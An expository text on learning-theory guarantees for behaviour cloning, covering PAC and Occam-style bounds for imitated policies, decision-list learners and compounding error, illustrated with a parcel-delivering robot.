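# Generalisation guarantees for policies learned from demonstrations in stochastic environments

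## What a guarantee for an imitated policy states

In imitation learning, a machine learns to act from recordings of a task being done. The recordings are called *demonstrations*, and whoever produced them is the *expert*, which could be a person with a joystick or a planning program. The expert need not be especially good at the task. The most common method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the recordings as labelled data. Each recorded situation is an input, the expert's action is the label, and the learner looks for a rule that predicts the label from the input. The learner doesn't consult the expert again or try out actions during training. Engineers train robot arms and self-driving cars this way, and Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, count the supervised fine-tuning of language models as another case.

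A generalisation guarantee for behaviour cloning is a theorem that bounds how much worse than the expert the learned policy can perform, given the number of demonstrations. Similar theorems have long existed for classifiers, but they cannot be reused unchanged because a policy's mistakes can change the inputs it receives later. A robot that turns into the wrong corridor receives different camera images from then on, whereas a spam filter receives the same next message whether or not it misjudged the last one.

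### The world, the run and the policy

Suppose a robot carries parcels through the corridors of a large building, where trolleys and locked doors block the way at random. Each delivery is one *run* of 100 steps. At every step the robot picks an action (forward, back, left or right), and the run scores 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The number of steps in a run is the *horizon*, $H$, so here $H = 100$.

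The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, $M = (\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, H)$. A state $x \in \mathcal{X}$ is a full description of the world at one moment: where the robot is, where the parcel is, which corridors are impassable. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P_h(x' \mid x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$ leads to state $x'$, and $r_h(x, a)$ is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. To produce a run, draw a first state $x_1$ from a starting distribution, let the policy pick $a_1$, draw $x_2$ from $P_1(\cdot \mid x_1, a_1)$, and continue to step $H$. The policy's performance is its expected total reward,

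$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right],$$

where the superscript on the expectation indicates which policy is choosing the actions. The robot earns nothing until the end of a run, so its $J(\pi)$ is simply the probability that a run succeeds.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the *reward range*. For the robot, $R = 1$. If every step could earn up to 1 point, $R$ could be as large as 100, and a bound proportional to $R$ would then be a hundred times weaker in absolute terms.

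A real robot cannot observe the full state. Its sensors may cover the corridor ahead but miss a locked door around the corner. A *partially observable* Markov decision process adds a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ and a probability $\Omega(o \mid x)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $x$. Many states can give the same observation, so a good policy may need some memory of what came before. Khardon (1999) studies this setting in *Learning to Take Actions*, where a policy is called a "strategy", and introduces the problem with an arcade game that has some fifty unlabelled buttons and rows of flashing bulbs. A friend wins round after round while you write down which button they press after each pattern of lights. Khardon asks when such notes are enough to win, and assumes nothing about the size or structure of the machine.

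Behaviour cloning learns only from sequences of observations and actions, without rewards, so the learner has no direct information about what the expert was trying to achieve. In the formulas below, $x_h$ is whatever the policy receives at step $h$, either the full state or only an observation.

### Error, failure probability and the policy class

Any set of demonstrations may be unlucky. Perhaps no corridor happened to be blocked on the days when somebody was recording. A theorem therefore cannot promise a good policy with certainty, and the usual form, *probably approximately correct* (PAC), makes two allowances. Write $\pi^\star$ for the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the learned one. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the demonstrations,

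$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the *performance gap*. Khardon's definition of learning to act has this form, with success probability as the measure of performance. The bound must hold for every expert policy in a given class, every world in a given family and every starting distribution in a given family, and the learner must run in time polynomial in quantities such as $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

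With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, if the expert delivers 90% of parcels, the robot's learned policy must deliver at least 85%. If a hundred teams each recorded their own demonstrations and trained their own robot, on average at most one team would get a policy that falls short of 85%. $\delta$ limits the chance that training produces such a policy, not the chance that a delivery fails. The policy stays the same after training, however many parcels the robot carries.

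The guarantee is relative to the expert's performance. If the expert delivers 30% of parcels, for example, a guarantee with a tolerance of five percentage points ensures only that the robot delivers at least 25%. Khardon points out that the proof of the basic result also works in the other direction, so the learner can't do much better than the expert.

The learner chooses $\hat\pi$ from a *policy class* $\Pi$, a set fixed before seeing the data. The robot's class contains the $2^{100}$ policies that an engineer can write in 100 bits of some fixed language. That is about $10^{30}$ policies, a tiny fraction of those possible. A robot with ten on/off sensors can receive 1,024 different observations, and with four actions there are $4^{1024} = 2^{2048}$ ways to assign an action to each, even without memory. The size of the class matters because each extra policy could be a bad one that matches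 the demonstrations by luck, and the Occam bound accounts for this possibility.

A problem is *realizable* when $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues assume this for most of their results. The assumption is strong for the robot, because the expert's whole way of driving has to fit in 100 bits. Demonstrations can refute it if the expert acts deterministically and no policy in $\Pi$ reproduces every recorded action. They can't confirm it, because a policy in $\Pi$ may fit all the recordings while the expert follows a more complicated rule outside $\Pi$ that differs only in situations nobody recorded.

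### Three kinds of error

People say that a cloned policy has "low error" and may mean any of three quantities. With $n$ recorded runs, the error on the recorded data is the fraction of recorded steps at which the policy would have acted differently from the expert:

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_h^i) \ne a_h^i\}.$$

A large neural network can often bring this to zero by memorising. The error on fresh states from the expert's runs is

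$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\left[\pi(x_h) \ne \pi^\star(x_h)\right],$$

which engineers estimate by setting some demonstrations aside before training. Here the expert is still driving, and the learned policy only comments from the passenger seat. The performance gap $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ is the only one of the three in which the learned policy drives.

Ordinary learning theory connects $\hat L$ to $L$ by assuming that training and test inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that this assumption fails for the last quantity because the learned policy influences the inputs it is tested on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, wrote $d_{\pi^\star}$ for the distribution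 of states the expert meets and $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states the learner meets. Behaviour cloning makes errors rare under $d_{\pi^\star}$, but the robot meets states drawn from $d_\pi$ when it runs the learned policy.

A two-step example shows the difference. A robot starts at a junction, where its view is clear in 98% of runs and a trolley hides part of the wall in the other 2%. The expert turns left in both cases, enters corridor B, and goes forward to the office door. The learned policy turns left when the view is clear, turns right when the trolley is there, and always goes forward in corridor B. On the expert's states, it errs on 2% of first steps and no second steps, so averaged over the two steps, $L = 1\%$. With 50 demonstrations, there is a 36% chance that none includes a trolley, in which case $\hat L = 0$.

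When the policy drives, it enters corridor C, on the right, in 2% of runs. The expert never visits this corridor, so the demonstrations don't show which way to go there. Going forward leads to another door of the same office, and going left leads down a stairwell. The gap is 0 if the policy goes forward and 0.02 if it goes left. Both versions of the policy have the same $\hat L$ and $L$, and no number of further demonstrations from this expert would distinguish them.

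When runs score 0 or 1, a gap of 0.02 is the largest possible over two steps for this value of $L$. If the learner would repeat all of the expert's actions in a run, it earns the same reward in that run. The gap is therefore at most $R$ times the probability that the two disagree somewhere in an expert's run, an inequality that Foster and colleagues prove in general. Over two steps, that probability is at most $2L$. The gap can be much larger when rewards span a wider range. Suppose a delivery scores 1 and a fall down the stairs scores $-1{,}000$. Adding 1,000 to every score puts the rewards between 0 and $R = 1{,}001$ without changing the gap, which is now $0.02 \times 1{,}001 \approx 20$. The robot loses about twenty deliveries' worth of value per run, although its error on the expert's states is still 1%. Long runs can also make the gap large, because the factor of 2 becomes $H$.

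In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured versions of all three quantities on a real robot arm that picks up a green ball and drops it in a basket. The study covered four types of neural network policy, 12 to 200 demonstrations, and 930 scored runs. Error on the training recordings ranked the amounts of data backwards, since the networks trained on only 12 demonstrations had the lowest error and succeeded least often. Held-out error was no better at ranking the types of network. Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved.

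Some of that reversal is an artefact, because Cowling's held-out error, an average deviation in joint positions, covers a longer stretch of future movement for some networks than for others. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can be compared fairly. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had a held-out error of 4.98 and succeeded in 38% of runs, while $\pi_{0.5}$ had an error of 5.11 and succeeded in 73%. The room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings, so changed conditions account for part of the failures. The study is good evidence that the three quantities can diverge in practice, but it tested one task on one arm, so it is weak evidence about how often they do.

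### Why the run is the unit of sampling

The theorems assume independent samples, but the steps within a run are strongly dependent. At step 42 the robot is one move away from where it was at step 41, and the same doors are locked. Whole runs can be independent if each one starts afresh, so $n$ is the number of runs. Two hundred demonstrations of 100 steps each therefore provide 200 samples, even though they contain 20,000 recorded actions.

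Foster and colleagues found that longer runs don't help in general, even though they contain more information. The standard bound on $L$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and does not improve as $H$ grows. Because steps within a run are dependent, that rate cannot be improved even for a class of two policies. For example, suppose a particular fire door stays shut for the whole of one run in a hundred. The chance that 200 demonstrations include no such run is $0.99^{200}$, about 13%, and extending each run to 1,000 steps would not change it.

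A reset makes the runs independent. In Khardon's arcade game, pressing the start button draws a new state from a fixed distribution $D$. Khardon takes this to mean that the source of problems is stationary, so other changes in the world don't affect which problems come next. For the robot, the blockages at the start of one run must not depend on what happened in the run before. They would if the robot dropped a parcel in a corridor and nobody picked it up. The mix of starting situations must also be the same in deployment as in the recordings, which fails if the expert drove at night and the robot works during office hours.

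In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot policies with memory, an operator resets and randomises the scene before every real-world run, and the analysis treats each run as an independent trial that succeeds or fails. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that trials may still be correlated if they share a setup or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. Cowling's 225 demonstrations, for instance, came in nine batches with slightly different lighting, so they probably amount to somewhat fewer than 225 independent samples. Even if runs are fully independent, a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. By the survey's calculation, 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is only 83.2%.

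### Four questions for any guarantee

The full guarantee wanted for the delivery robot is that, with probability at least 0.99 over the draw of $n$ independent demonstrations, the learned policy's chance of success in a fresh 100-step run from the same starting distribution is at most 0.05 below the expert's. Published and advertised guarantees often leave some of these details implicit, and a reader can recover them by asking four questions.

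1. Compared with whom? Usually with the expert who made the recordings, but sometimes with the best policy in the class, which may be much worse. Sriraman and colleagues compare the learner with an error-free version of an expert whose recorded actions contain errors, which is a harder standard to meet.
2. Scored how? The symbol $\varepsilon$ is no help here. In Khardon's theorem it is a loss of success probability, and in the paper by Ross and colleagues it is the rate of wrong actions per step. A policy with a 5% error rate per step makes, on average, five wrong choices over the 100 steps of an expert's run, and that is a very different thing from losing 5 deliveries in 100.
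3. Under which distribution? A figure computed on held-out demonstrations describes the states that the expert reaches. A claim about deployment has to cover the states that the learner reaches, and somebody has to have shown how to get from one to the other.
4. Counted in what unit? A seller who offers the robot with a guarantee "based on 20,000 examples" may have 20,000 runs, or 200.

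## Counting policies: the Occam bound for learning to act

The simplest guarantee for behaviour cloning comes from counting policies. A bad policy can match a few demonstrations by luck, but each further demonstration makes that less likely. If the policy class is small enough, probably no bad policy in it will match them all. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used this argument for classifiers in *Occam's Razor* (1987). Khardon extended it to policies in a 1996 conference paper and a 1999 journal article.

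### The bound for classifiers

Let $F$ be a finite set of classifiers, one of which labels every input correctly. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples, drawn independently from a distribution $D$, and returns any classifier in $F$ that agrees with all of them. Suppose some classifier $g$ mislabels more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from $D$. The chance that $g$ gets one random example right is less than $1-\varepsilon$, so the chance that it gets all $n$ right is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. There are at most $|F|$ such classifiers, and the chance that at least one of them survives is at most $|F|(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Because $1-\varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, this is no more than $\delta$ whenever

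$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) restates the theorem in this form. If $F$ holds the $2^{100}$ spam filters that fit in 100 bits, 1,479 labelled messages are enough for an error of at most 5%, with 99% confidence. For $b$-bit descriptions, $\ln|F| = b\ln 2$, so a class of shorter descriptions needs fewer examples, which is the link to Occam's razor.

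The argument requires independent examples from the same distribution as the test inputs, so an engineer can't apply it to the individual steps of recorded runs.

This is easy to avoid in a deterministic world. Tadepalli and Natarajan (1996), in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, studied learners that watch a teacher solve integrals or sliding-tile puzzles, where an operation always has the same effect on a given state. The starting problem and the solver therefore determine the whole sequence of operations. This makes a solved problem a single labelled example, with the problem as the input and the sequence as the label, so the classification theorem applies with the same number of examples.

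This doesn't work for the delivery robot because its world is random, so there is no function from starting points to runs for the learner to find. Two runs can begin in the same place and differ from step 30 onwards because somebody moved a trolley.

### Khardon's theorem

Khardon's policies are deterministic but may have memory, in the form of a small state machine. A policy's action depends on the current observation, the goal of the run and the machine's current state. The learner has no information about what the actions do, and the world may change even while the agent waits. A policy is *consistent* with a recorded run if, at every step, it would have taken the recorded action given the recorded history so far.

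The theorem concerns runs that either succeed or fail. Let the expert follow a deterministic policy $\pi^\star$ in a finite class $\Pi$, and let the learner return any policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ that is consistent with

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

independent runs of the expert. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\hat\pi$ succeeds with probability at least $J(\pi^\star) - \varepsilon$. The number of runs is the same as the number of examples in the classification theorem.

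The proof begins with the probability of a particular run $\tau = (x_1, a_1, \dots, x_H, a_H, x_{H+1})$, where $x_{H+1}$ is the final observation. When a deterministic policy $\pi$ acts, this probability is

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau) = \underbrace{P(x_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} P(x_{h+1} \mid x_1, a_1, \dots, x_h, a_h)}_{\text{depends on the world}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\{\pi \text{ takes } a_h \text{ after this history}\}}_{\text{1 if } \pi \text{ is consistent with } \tau,\ \text{otherwise 0}}.$$

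If $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ are both consistent with $\tau$, the second product is 1 for both and the world's part is the same. So two deterministic policies give equal probability to any run that both can produce. We can picture all the world's randomness as drawn before the run starts. With the same draws, the two policies produce identical runs until the first step at which they choose different actions.

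The next step turns agreement on the expert's runs into performance on the learner's. Write $C(\pi)$ for the set of runs consistent with $\pi$, and suppose that $\hat\pi$ is consistent with at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the expert's runs. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\hat\pi) &\ge \mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}[\text{success and } \tau \in C(\pi^\star)] \\
&= \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}[\text{success and } \tau \in C(\hat\pi)] \\
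&\ge \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}[\text{success}] - \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}[\tau \notin C(\hat\pi)] \\
&\ge J(\pi^\star) - \varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The top line ignores the learner's successes in runs that the expert could not have produced. The equality holds because both sides add up the probabilities of the same runs, the successful ones that both policies can produce, and each run has the same probability under either policy. The remaining lines subtract every run in which the two policies disagree, as if the learner failed all of them. Suppose the expert delivers 90% of parcels and the learned policy would have matched every action in 96% of the expert's runs. Then at least 86% of the expert's runs are both successful and fully matched. The learner produces those same runs with the same probabilities, so it delivers at least 86% of parcels.

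What remains is to show that the learner probably returns a policy of this kind. Consider a fixed policy that departs from the expert, at one step or more, in over a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's runs. Its chance of being consistent with $n$ independent runs is below

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n} = \frac{\delta}{|\Pi|}.$$

The class contains at most $|\Pi|$ such policies. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities), the chance that any of them survives is at most $\delta$. If none does, every consistent policy is good, so the learner can return any of them.

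Foster and colleagues use the same technique to move from the learner's runs to the expert's, and describe it as perhaps the most critical step of their proof. Their bound also has the form $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with a larger constant. It applies to a learner that minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the expert's action.

### What the number of runs depends on

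With $|\Pi| = 2^{100}$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the robot needs $20 \times (69.3 + 4.6)$, or 1,479 runs. If the engineer had written down a single policy before anyone recorded a run, 93 matching runs would have been enough. The other 1,386 are needed to choose among $2^{100}$ policies after seeing the data.

| Case | Runs required |
|---|---|
| 100-bit policies, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ | 1,479 |
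| 200-bit policies | 2,865 |
| $\delta$ reduced to one in a million | 1,663 |
| $\varepsilon$ reduced to 0.01 | 7,392 |
| Runs of 1,000 steps instead of 100 | 1,479 |
| A building with ten times as many corridors | 1,479 |

Higher confidence requires few extra demonstrations, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, but higher precision requires many. With 200 demonstrations, the formula gives $\varepsilon = 73.9/200 = 0.37$, so a robot that copies a 90% expert is guaranteed to deliver only 53% of parcels. With 73 or fewer demonstrations, $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1 and the bound provides no guarantee.

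The horizon doesn't appear in the bound because the proof compares policies once per run. Longer runs give a policy more opportunities to err, but they also make the demonstrations longer, and a consistent policy has to match every step. A policy that errs at random on one step in a thousand of the expert's runs departs from the expert in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. It could do much more damage in the longer task, but a few demonstrations would be enough to rule it out.

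The bound doesn't depend on the size of the world because the world's part of $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)$ is the same for both policies. Khardon adds that the theorem holds for any random process, including non-Markov ones in which the next observation depends on the entire history.

Both quantities can still affect the number of runs required through the policy class. A larger building may need a policy with a longer description. If the robot used a separate 100-bit rule for each of its 100 steps, the whole policy would take 10,000 bits and the requirement would rise to about 138,700 runs. Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all empirical work shares parameters across steps, so in practice the description rarely grows with the horizon like this.

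The bound is often pessimistic because it treats every disagreement with the expert as a lost delivery. If there is room on both sides, a policy that passes trolleys on the left delivers as many parcels as an expert who passes them on the right. But the learner would reject that policy after the first recorded trolley, because the demonstrations contain no rewards to show that the difference is harmless.

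### Policies of different lengths

An engineer rarely knows beforehand how many bits the policy will take. Setting a limit of 1,000 bits to be safe would make the bound much weaker, even if a 40-bit policy turned out to fit the data. Giving each policy its own tolerance, based on the length of its description, avoids this problem.

Choose a language before looking at the demonstrations, such that no complete description is the beginning of another. Write $|\pi|$ for the length of policy $\pi$ in bits. In any such language, the sum of $2^{-|\pi|}$ over all policies is at most 1 (this is Kraft's inequality). The total failure probability $\delta$ can therefore be divided among the policies, with a share of $\delta\,2^{-|\pi|}$ for each. Now set

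$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \frac{|\pi|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $\pi$ departs from the expert in more than a fraction $\varepsilon(\pi)$ of runs, its chance of matching all $n$ demonstrations is below $e^{-\varepsilon(\pi)n} = \delta\,2^{-|\pi|}$. Summed over all such policies, these chances total at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every consistent policy has a performance gap of at most $\varepsilon(\pi)$. With 1,479 demonstrations, this bound is about 0.022 for a 40-bit policy, 0.05 for a 100-bit policy and 0.14 for a 300-bit policy.

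Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the chapter *Occam's Razor*, describe such a learner as compressing its data. A demonstration of 100 steps with four possible actions can hold up to 200 bits of choices, so 1,479 demonstrations can hold almost 300,000 bits. A consistent 100-bit policy reproduces all of those choices from the observations alone. A lookup table of the expert's actions is also consistent, but its length grows in proportion to $n$, so $\varepsilon(\pi)$ never shrinks. For classifiers, Kearns and Vazirani allow the description to grow more slowly than the number of examples, as $n^\beta$ with $\beta < 1$. Their theorem requires more examples as $\beta$ approaches 1.

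Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that the proof works because there are few short descriptions, not because simple policies are more likely to be right. As an example, Shalizi numbers all classification rules and keeps only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$ for some prime $m$ up to the number of data points. Most of these rules are enormous programs, but the bound still holds for them because there are so few.

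This objection seems right, and it applies equally to policies. The engineer could replace the robot's class with $2^{100}$ extremely complicated policies, and 1,479 runs would still be enough for any of them that matched. But the engineer would no longer have any reason to expect a match, because people usually drive by rules that have a short description in some natural language of conditions and actions. The engineer also has to choose that language before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen the data can invent a language in which the winning policy takes one bit.

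### Finding a consistent policy

The theorem bounds the number of demonstrations the learner needs, but gives no method for finding a consistent policy. Trying all $2^{100}$ policies at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Rivest distinguishes an economical learner, which needs few examples, from an efficient one, which needs little computation.

Ordered rule lists allow both. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the policy takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. A list for the robot could be "if the way ahead is blocked, turn left; if the office sign is visible, turn right; otherwise go forward". Rivest called such lists *decision lists* and showed how to learn them for yes-or-no classification. Khardon extended the method to many actions.

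The algorithm is greedy. It pools all recorded situation-action pairs and looks for any rule that gives the expert's action in every pooled situation where its condition holds. It adds that rule to the end of the list, removes the situations the rule covers, and repeats until the pool is empty. With the list above, the algorithm can't begin with "if the office sign is visible, turn right" when the recordings include a blocked corridor with a visible sign, because the expert turned left there. It can add that rule once the rule about blocked corridors has removed those cases.

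If the expert follows such a list, the algorithm can always find a rule to add while situations remain in the pool. One such rule is the first on the expert's list that applies to any remaining situation. No earlier rule applies to any of them, so the expert must have used this one wherever its condition holds. The algorithm can also choose a different acceptable rule, because the expert's list still explains whatever situations are left.

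To apply the theorem, one has to count the lists. Suppose that there are $d$ on/off sensors and $d$ actions, and that each condition tests $k$ sensors. Khardon allows six tests per sensor: it is on, it is off, the goal requires it on, the goal requires it off, and the negations of the two tests on the goal. That makes $d\binom{d}{k}6^k$ possible rules, and ordering them all in every possible way gives at most

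$$\left[d\binom{d}{k}6^k\right]!$$

policies. With $d = 10$ and $k = 1$ there are 600 rules. The logarithm of $600!$ is about 3,242, so for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the theorem requires about 65,000 runs. If the learner returns at most ten rules, there are only about $600^{10}$ lists and the requirement drops to about 1,370 runs. With two tests per condition, the figures are about 2.8 million runs for all orderings and about 2,030 for ten rules.

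The figure of 65,000 runs is so large mostly because it counts orderings of rules instead of policies, and most rules in a list of 600 single-test rules never fire. Any rule that does fire eliminates at least one possible value of a sensor or goal setting for all the rules below it. Ten sensors with two values and ten goal settings with three (on, off or irrelevant) allow at most 30 such eliminations, followed by one rule that catches whatever is left. Every policy in the class therefore has an equivalent list of at most 31 rules, and about 4,060 runs are enough for the whole class. Kearns and Vazirani similarly shorten yes-or-no lists with single-variable conditions, which they encode in a number of bits proportional to $d \log d$.

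A guarantee for ten-rule lists doesn't cover a list of 25 rules. Rivest notes that finding the shortest consistent list is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. One heuristic he suggests is to pick, at each step, the rule that explains the most examples. The length-based bound covers any list the algorithm returns. If each entry in the list is one of the 600 rules or an end mark, a ten-rule list needs about 1,500 runs and a 25-rule list about 3,420. The engineer can let the algorithm finish, count the rules and then calculate the tolerance.

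Khardon also treats more expressive lists, whose conditions can contain variables, as in "if some block $x$ is clear and the goal places it on $y$". The same list therefore works for any number of objects. The learner can construct concepts that the observations lack, such as "above", which it defines recursively from "on". It computes every definition of an allowed form and adds the results as extra inputs to the greedy algorithm. For policies with a little memory, it tries every small state machine. The running time is polynomial when the number of variables per rule and the size of the memory are fixed, but it grows exponentially in both.

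### Policies built from subroutines

People often describe a task in terms of smaller tasks they already know how to do. Suppose the robot has a subroutine for getting past obstacles, and the expert's rule list can call it as if it were an action. Khardon found that learnability depends on how the subroutine returns control.

In one arrangement, the main list rechecks its conditions at every step, and the subroutine acts for one step at a time. The greedy algorithm then still works for policies without memory, because the learner can compute what the subroutine would do in any recorded situation and compare this with what the expert did. The number of goals a subroutine can receive must be limited, since each combination of subroutine and goal counts as a further action.

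In the other arrangement, used by ordinary programming languages, the subroutine keeps control until it reaches its own goal. The same observation can then lead to different actions, depending on whether the subroutine is running. If labels show whether the main list or the subroutine produced each recorded action, the learner can separate the data and proceed as before. Without labels, deciding whether any consistent policy exists is NP-complete, even with one known subroutine, two actions and conditions that test a single sensor.

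Khardon proves this by translating logical formulas into demonstrations. Each variable in the formula has two sensors, one for "true" and one for "false". A set of two-step runs forces every consistent list to contain a rule for exactly one sensor of each pair, which amounts to choosing a truth value. Each clause adds one more run, which is consistent with the list only if the chosen values satisfy that clause. An algorithm that could always find a consistent policy would therefore solve 3SAT, an NP-complete problem.

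With ten sensors, adding a known subroutine as an eleventh action raises the requirement for a ten-rule list only from about 1,370 runs to about 1,390, so the number of demonstrations is not the obstacle. The hardness result also concerns the worst case and policies written in this form. In classification, Rivest describes a family of formulas that is hard to learn in its own form but easy to learn as part of a larger family, so a learner that searches a larger policy class might avoid the difficulty. Khardon concludes that, in practice, demonstrations of such policies need labels.

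### The blocks-world experiment

Khardon (1997), in *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains*, tested a version of the greedy algorithm in a system called L2Act. One test domain was the blocks world, a standard planning problem in which the agent must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given configuration. The demonstrations came from a planning program that solved random problems with eight blocks. L2Act learned rules with variables but without invented concepts or memory. A test counted as a success only if the policy solved the whole problem.

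The learned policies solved about 80% of new problems with eight blocks and about 60% of problems with 20 blocks. The planner could not solve any of the 20-block problems. Khardon also reports that the learned policies' solutions were shorter than those of known heuristics. The largest training sets held about 315 runs, with 4,800 steps in total, and learning took roughly 130 minutes on a workstation of the time.

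None of this follows from the theorem. The planner didn't follow a rule list, so no policy in the class matched its demonstrations exactly, and the system had to accept imperfect rules. The 20-block problems also come from a different starting distribution. Even if a consistent policy had existed, 315 runs would guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 (with $\delta = 0.01$) only for policies up to 84 bits long. By Khardon's count, a rule with three conditions takes about 42 bits when the vocabulary has five predicates and five actions, so 84 bits is enough for two such rules.

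The results are encouraging because the method worked even where Khardon's proofs did not apply, but they depended on the expert. In the logistics domain, where the task is to transport packages, the planner's demonstrations were too irregular for the algorithm. Khardon got results similar to those in the blocks world only after replacing the planner with a hand-written strategy, which no policy in the class matched exactly either.

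### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The expert must be deterministic because the proof relies on $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ giving equal probability to every run that both can produce. If the expert tosses a coin at each junction, the probability of a run also depends on the coin tosses, and the equality fails.

The records must contain no errors because the learner discards a policy after one mismatch. If one recorded action in a thousand is wrong, about 140 of the robot's 1,479 runs contain an error, and the learner would discard even the expert's own policy.

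The expert and the learner must have the same observations. Suppose the expert turns left after hearing over the radio that the right-hand corridor is locked, but the recordings contain only the camera images. The expert's choice carries information about the doors, so what follows a left turn in the recordings differs from what follows one by a robot without a radio. The world's part of the run's probability is then no longer the same for both.

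The starting distribution and the behaviour of the world must also be the same during recording and deployment, since the proof compares $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ in one fixed world.

The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy only to ensure that the learner can always find a consistent policy. The union bound covers every policy in $\Pi$ whether or not the expert's is among them. A buyer who is told that a robot policy matched 1,479 independent runs can therefore apply the bound without believing that the expert drove by a 100-bit rule. The buyer does need to know that the seller fixed the class before seeing the runs, and that the policy matched every run, with none left out as untypical.

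Khardon sketched a variant that trains only on successful runs, and left open whether some version of the theorem holds for randomised policies or noisy demonstrations. Foster and colleagues have since proved a version for randomised experts.

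## From prediction error to performance over a whole run

The horizon doesn't appear in Khardon's theorem. Yet after 2010 the usual view was that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows with the square of the horizon. That view came from a bound by Ross and Bagnell, which starts from the learner's error at a single step, the figure engineers normally measure. Both results are correct, and they differ mostly because of what each proof counts and how the policy class grows with the length of the task.

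### Multiplying the per-step error by the horizon

Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let $L(\hat\pi)$ be the learned policy's average error per step in the expert's runs. The classical argument first bounds $L(\hat\pi)$ and then converts that bound into a bound on lost reward.

A run in which the policy never departs from the expert adds nothing to $L$, and any other run can add at most its full share. A policy with $L > \varepsilon$ therefore departs from the expert in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. By the counting argument of the Occam bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every consistent policy in $\Pi$ has

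$$L(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the conversion, recall that the gap is at most $R$ times the probability of a disagreement somewhere in a run. That probability can't exceed the sum of the error probabilities over the $H$ steps, which is $HL$. Hence

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le R\,H\,L(\hat\pi) \le R\,H\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Ross and Bagnell proved the conversion for tasks in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In that case $R = H$, and the extra cost is at most $H^2 L$. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer run gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps on which an early mistake can add cost.

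The conversion can't be improved if we know only $L$. Suppose a policy makes a mistake at the first step in a fraction $q$ of runs and makes no other mistake on the expert's states. Its error averaged over the $H$ steps is $L = q/H$. If the policy loses all $H$ points whenever it makes that mistake, its average loss is $qH = H^2L$. Ross and Bagnell gave an example with a loss of this order, which according to Foster and colleagues needs only three states.

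### What a mistake costs

Researchers call this effect *compounding error*. To put numbers on it, suppose the robot earns one point for each step on its route, up to 100 points in a run, and the learned policy errs independently at 0.1% of steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth by asking when the first mistake happens. It falls on step $h$ with probability $0.001 \times 0.999^{h-1}$. If the robot is lost from then on, it forfeits the remaining $101-h$ points, and the expected loss is

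$$\sum_{h=1}^{100} (101-h)\times 0.001 \times 0.999^{h-1} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

The bound $H^2L$ gives a loss of 10 points. The actual loss is about half of that because first mistakes are spread along the run instead of all happening at step 1. In runs of 200 steps, the expected loss is 18.8 points, almost four times this actual loss.

If the robot loses one point for each mistake and then continues as before, the expected loss over 100 steps is 0.1 points. The same error rate can therefore lead to losses that differ by a factor of 49.

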